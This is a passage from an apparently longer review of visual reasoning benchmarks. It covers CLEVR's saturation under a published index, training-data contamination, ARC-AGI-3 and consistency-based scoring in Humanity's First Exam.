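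Researchers knew every picture and question in the training set for FiLM or MAC. They could leave out cyan cubes, as CoGenT does, and be sure that the system had not learned about them from CLEVR pictures. A VLM's training data may include billions of pictures and pages that outsiders cannot inspect. Hoehing and colleagues warn that this training data may already include old test data, so they took their own photographs.

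The risk is high for CLEVR because its pictures and most of its answers have been public since 2017, and anyone can use the code to make more. A VLM could have been trained on the exact picture used to test it, or on thousands of others in the same style. InternVL2.5's 90.3% could therefore reflect general ability, practice on CLEVR, or both, even though Kamali and Kordjamshidi did not train it on CLEVR themselves.

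Generating new scenes with the same software, as CVT-Bench does, prevents a model from relying on memorised answers to particular pictures, but the shapes, colours and style of question are still familiar. Changing the viewpoint is a stronger test because CLEVR has no such questions, though a model may have been trained on them in other data. To show that a skill transfers to something new, researchers would need either a record of the model's training data or a model they trained themselves. Training their own is practical for small models, as the counting experiments show, but the results reveal little about the largest ones.

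## What benchmark saturation is and what it reveals about evaluation

NS-VQA scored 99.8% on CLEVR in 2018, leaving only 0.2 points to gain. Later systems differed from it, and from each other, by a few tenths of a point. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, but they use the word for several situations. CLEVR is less clearly saturated under the most exact definition available than its scores suggest.

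### Saturation, stagnation and human-level performance

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems' scores are too close together to tell the systems apart reliably and are near the highest that seems reachable. If the scores are that close together but not near the highest that seems reachable, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

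CLEVR's first results came close to stagnation. Three of the four methods that used the image scored between 48.4% and 52.3%, far below the ceiling, and only the attention model did better, at 68.5%. A year later, systems of a new kind had passed 95%. The early scores were low because of limits in the systems, not the test, so a stagnated benchmark can become useful again when better systems appear.

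Systems can surpass human performance on a benchmark before they saturate it. CLEVR systems passed the human score of 92.6% in 2017, but the test still distinguished between them above that level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no human score or a poorly measured one.

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends on the definition used. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) treat BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as saturated on the basis of high scores alone (90.0% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for Gemini). Akhtar and colleagues classify it as unsaturated, using a definition that also considers whether the best systems can still be distinguished.

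### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number. Let *s₁* be the best score on a benchmark, *s₅* the fifth best and *n* the number of test questions. They estimate the sampling error of a score *s* as:

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*^α)

With α = 1, this is the usual formula for the error in a percentage measured on *n* independent questions. The researchers set α to 0.5, which treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. They chose this value because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

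The remaining steps compare the gap between the two scores with the error in that gap:

SE_Δ = √(SE(*s₁*)² + SE(*s₅*)²)

*R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / SE_Δ

index = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the normalised range. If the five systems tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As their scores spread out, the index falls towards 0. An index below 0.01 counts as very low, below 0.3 as low, below 0.7 as moderate, below 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high. The researchers also apply a standard significance test, in which they treat the top systems as alike if *R* is at most 1.96.

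The formula does not measure how far scores are from the ceiling. Five systems tied at 30% would have an index of 1, the same as five tied at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and accept that the index can be high when progress on a benchmark has only stalled. CLEVR does not need a stand-in, because a perfect system would score 100%.

### The index for CLEVR

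Five of the best-known CLEVR systems score within a percentage point of each other: NS-VQA (99.8%), MDETR (99.7%), NS-CL (99.2%), Transparency by Design (99.1%) and MAC (98.9%). The test has 149,988 questions, so even small differences can be measured precisely. If the questions are treated as independent, the 0.9-point gap between NS-VQA and MAC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

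An index of 0.09 counts as low saturation, but the gap of 1.56 standard errors is below 1.96, so the significance test cannot separate the scores. The two results differ because their thresholds are far apart. A gap of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an index of 0.02, while high saturation starts at an index of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.6 standard errors. Most benchmarks in the "low" band therefore have top systems that the significance test cannot separate.

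Other systems have scored higher than some of these five. The version of NS-VQA that Li, Huang and colleagues trained with back-search reached 100%, and LEFT and NeSyCoCo both reached about 99.5%. The table repeats the calculation with those scores and with other values of α. The scores for NS-VQA and NS-CL are validation scores, but the validation set is almost the same size as the test set.

| Scores compared | α | Error in the gap | Range | Index | Saturation |
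|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known five, 99.8% to 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.0058 | 1.56 | 0.09 | low |
| Five highest, 100% to 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.0036 | 1.40 | 0.14 | low |
| Three highest, 100% to 99.7% | 0.5 | 0.0028 | 1.08 | 0.31 | moderate |
| Best-known five, full test size | 1 | 0.0003 | 30.7 | 0.00 | very low |
| Best-known five, test size ignored | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |

The last two rows use the same scores as the first, so changing α alone can move CLEVR from one end of the scale to the other. Akhtar and colleagues report that changing α from 0.5 to 1 hardly altered the order of their 60 benchmarks, but that only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

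For CLEVR, the full test size is a more sensible choice than the effective size of 387. On the full test, NS-VQA gets about 300 questions wrong and MAC about 1,650, a difference too large to be luck. With an effective size of 387, the same scores would mean roughly one wrong answer against four, which could easily be luck. Because ten questions share each picture, using the full size makes the estimated error somewhat too small, but not by enough to matter when the gap between the two scores is 30 times that error.

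CLEVR can therefore still rank systems within about a point of the ceiling. It can separate NS-VQA from MDETR, whose scores differ by 0.1 points, or more than five standard errors on the full test set. That comparison applies only to the two trained networks. Repeated training runs of MAC varied by about 0.11 points, so a gap of 0.1 gives little reason to prefer one design over the other.

A larger test measures performance more precisely, but this does not help if the questions do not require the ability the test is meant to measure. MDETR outscores MAC on CLEVR by more than chance can explain, yet scores far below it on CLOSURE. Ten times as many CLEVR questions would have measured MDETR's lead more precisely but given no sign of the reversal.

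### What sixty text benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 benchmarks, mainly from model developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 rated very high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

That trend with age is modest and not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included the other properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The researchers think developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test. Popularity explained little once they accounted for age.

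Part of the link between size and saturation comes from the formula, because a larger *n* makes the estimated error smaller, which lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. The chosen value of α weakens this effect but does not remove it.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest, and those with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts, however, seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

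The study excludes benchmarks with images, so it doesn't cover CLEVR or its successors. It also relies on a single snapshot of each public leaderboard, and these leaderboards may omit new models or use different test conditions. CLEVR would be an unusual case anyway because it is both old and very large, and saturation tends to be higher in older benchmarks but lower in larger ones.

### When a ceiling score means mastery

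Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as a fault. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that systems have mastered that ability. They also describe a plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where scores fell short partly because some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

CLEVR's answers don't have this problem. A near-perfect score shows mastery of a clearly defined task, answering questions from 90 known families about randomly arranged shapes. The score becomes misleading when someone gives the task a broader name, such as "spatial reasoning", because it still measures only the narrower task.

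Kuhnle distinguishes application-focused from capability-focused evaluation, and argues that researchers went wrong by using one fixed dataset for both. Application-focused evaluation suits the tasks that machine learning developed around, such as speech recognition. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing speech, so the best available description of the task is a large sample of recordings, and a fresh sample of the same kind is a fair test. Capability-focused evaluation is for abilities such as counting and comparing positions, where people can state the rules and the rules apply to cases unlike any in the sample.

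On this account, a score of 99% would show that a model is good enough if its application were answering CLEVR questions, but nobody needs a model for that. Johnson and colleagues built the dataset to diagnose abilities, and a random sample from the training distribution is a poor test of whether a model has learned a rule that should hold outside that distribution.

### Retiring, extending or refreshing a test

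Researchers noticed benchmark plateaus well before anyone proposed an index. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Ott and colleagues that described the pattern without a numerical criterion. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when a benchmark should be revised or retired, publishing the uncertainty in its scores, and reporting results for separate skills as well as the total.

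Researchers usually respond to a saturated test by creating a harder one. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, for example, followed BIG-Bench Hard. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to address saturation, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. A harder test leaves room for scores to improve, but it can also measure different skills. A test of graduate-level knowledge does not show whether models ever mastered the easier skills in the tests it replaced.

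Another option is to keep collecting new questions. On Dynabench, people write questions that current models get wrong. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj recommend such "living" tests because memorising a fixed set of answers no longer helps. However, scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the questions have changed.

For CLEVR, the three options have very different value:

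- Refreshing it with new scenes and questions from the same generator would defeat a model that had memorised the published answers. It would do nothing about the ceiling, because the systems trained on CLEVR already score about 99% on unseen questions of that kind.
- Extending it means changing the generator. CoGenT, CLOSURE, Super-CLEVR and CVT-Bench all do this, and each exposed large differences between systems that standard CLEVR had placed close together.
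- Retiring it makes sense for ranking systems trained on its 700,000 questions. It can still be useful for others, since saturation depends on which systems one compares. InternVL2.5's 90.3%, for example, leaves plenty of room for differences.

A specialised system that scores well below 99% on standard CLEVR probably has a fault worth finding. This makes the old test a reasonable first check, as long as nobody treats a pass as the final result.

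### The other end of the scale

A visual benchmark can also lose usable range at the bottom of its scale, if models can answer many of its questions without the picture. Models can score about 47% this way on CLEVR and up to 60% on *HumanVQA*. If a system can get 60% by guessing from the text, a score of 80% may mean that it is using the picture for only half of the questions and guessing the rest.

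Text also influences scores on visual tests less directly, through training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, describes models trained on a fixed amount of image data and increasing amounts of text. As the share of text rose from zero to 80%, scores improved on all four groups of visual benchmarks. The gains were steady for basic perception and spatial tasks, and much larger for tests of knowledge and of reading text and charts.

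These models scored higher with the same amount of visual training, so a higher score on a visual benchmark may not mean better vision. More text may simply help a model understand the question. The models did receive the pictures, so the gains don't prove that they ignored them.

The same researchers also found what they call "vision laziness" in models that started to learn from images late in training. The visual parts of these models developed less, and the models relied more on what they had already learned from text. To detect this, a benchmark needs a second score for answering without the picture, which CLEVR has had since 2016. Another safeguard is to make the common answers differ between training and test questions, so that relying on habits learned from the training answers lowers a model's score. VQA-CP did this by rearranging an older set of questions about photographs.

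### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI puzzle tests show how quickly a benchmark can now reach its ceiling. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

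The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* that some of the earlier progress on its ARC benchmark came from training on similar puzzles. It describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Keeping the test puzzles private does little to prevent such training from raising scores if they closely resemble the public ones. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

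CLEVR openly allowed the same kind of dense practice, since its training set came from the same generator as its test set. To counter such practice in the third version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private tasks unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid, of which 25 are public and 110 private. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the goal and the rules.

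The score also depends on efficiency. A level's score is the square of the ratio of a strong human player's move count to the model's. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different results for the same model in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and software condenses the history when it gets long.

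| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, the four settings are spread over 24 points, in the expected order. On the adapted setup, they lie within 1.5 points of each other, in no sensible order. The same games, played by the same model, are therefore near saturation on the adapted setup but still informative on the standard one.

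In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal notes that this too required the adapted setup. OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retained reasoning and condensed histories raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

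It seems fair to credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the 100%, as long as one describes it as the result of a model with a better memory. One could object that the adapted setup contributed to the score, since the foundation itself had warned against software that contains strategies for the games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapted setup is different because it gives the model a better memory and no advice about how to play.

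Engineering can matter a great deal for weaker models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model that ran offline on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes this to many separate choices, including files where the model recorded rules it had confirmed. A benchmark score reflects the whole system, and NS-VQA's score likewise depended partly on its hand-written code.

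A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of a general ability than 99% on CLEVR, because ARC-AGI-3's private games have different rules from its public ones. Outsiders still cannot rule out that a developer trained on many invented games of the same type. The scoring also caps results at 100%, however few moves a system needs. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so the adapted test can measure little further improvement.

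### Humanity's First Exam and the demand for consistency

Benchmark makers can also restore some of the spread between models' scores by requiring several correct answers for each point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model gets four tries at each question and passes a family only if every try is correct, so all 16 answers must be right.

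The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The stricter measure also separates models that the ordinary one places close together:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
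| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this drop comes simply from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors are mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

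The saturation index roughly reflects the change. For the five best single-try scores, which run from 97.8% to 96.1%, it is about 0.89, close to the top band. For the five best family scores, it is about 0.48. CLEVR's index was 0.09 even though its systems scored higher, mainly because CLEVR has 276 times as many questions.

Like Mouselinos and colleagues' rearranged scenes, the variants test whether models still answer correctly after a small change that should not make an easy question hard. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

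Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematics and procedures family of tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision family. CLEVR also tests position and counting, so the near-perfect scores of 2018 did not mean that either problem was solved.

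The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also never had to be right 16 times. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, so many would probably fail some families through carelessness.

CLEVR has about ten questions for each picture, so it could have had a stricter score of this kind from the start, with a system passing a picture only if it answered all ten correctly. If errors were independent, a system with 98.9% accuracy on questions would pass about 90% of pictures, and one with 99.8% would pass 98%. The gap between them would grow from 0.9 points to more than eight, which would make differences between systems easier to see, but the questions would still come from the same 90 families.

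### CLEVR as a laboratory

Researchers still use CLEVR's generator, although the original test is nearly solved. Those who study how models learn need data in which they control every detail. High scores on the original test don't matter to them because they compare models that they have trained in slightly different ways.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes an experiment of this type, which tests whether a model that learns a concept by answering questions about pictures can then use it to draw pictures, and the reverse. The researchers used CLEVR's scene graphs to remove every example involving a concept, such as "yellow" or "behind-right", from one part of the training data while leaving the other part intact. They compared the resulting model with one that had the concept in both parts and one that had it in neither. They could not have done this reliably with photographs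 and captions from the internet, because no one can be sure that a concept is absent from them.

| Concept | From answering to drawing | From drawing to answering |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | no transfer | no transfer |
| Shape | no transfer | no transfer |
| Spatial relation | some transfer | almost none |
| Size | some transfer | almost none |
| Number of objects | some transfer | slight transfer |

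A model that had answered questions about "behind-right" but never drawn it could draw that arrangement better than a model that had never encountered it. A model that had drawn yellow objects but never answered questions about them could not answer such questions at first. After the researchers added examples of those questions, it learned to answer them faster than a model with no experience of yellow.

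The experiment is a limited guide to larger models. It used 100 questions or drawing prompts per concept and a single random seed, and another AI model judged the drawings, so small differences in the results could be due to chance. But the comparison is cleaner than in most studies of current models, because the researchers know exactly which concepts each model had seen.
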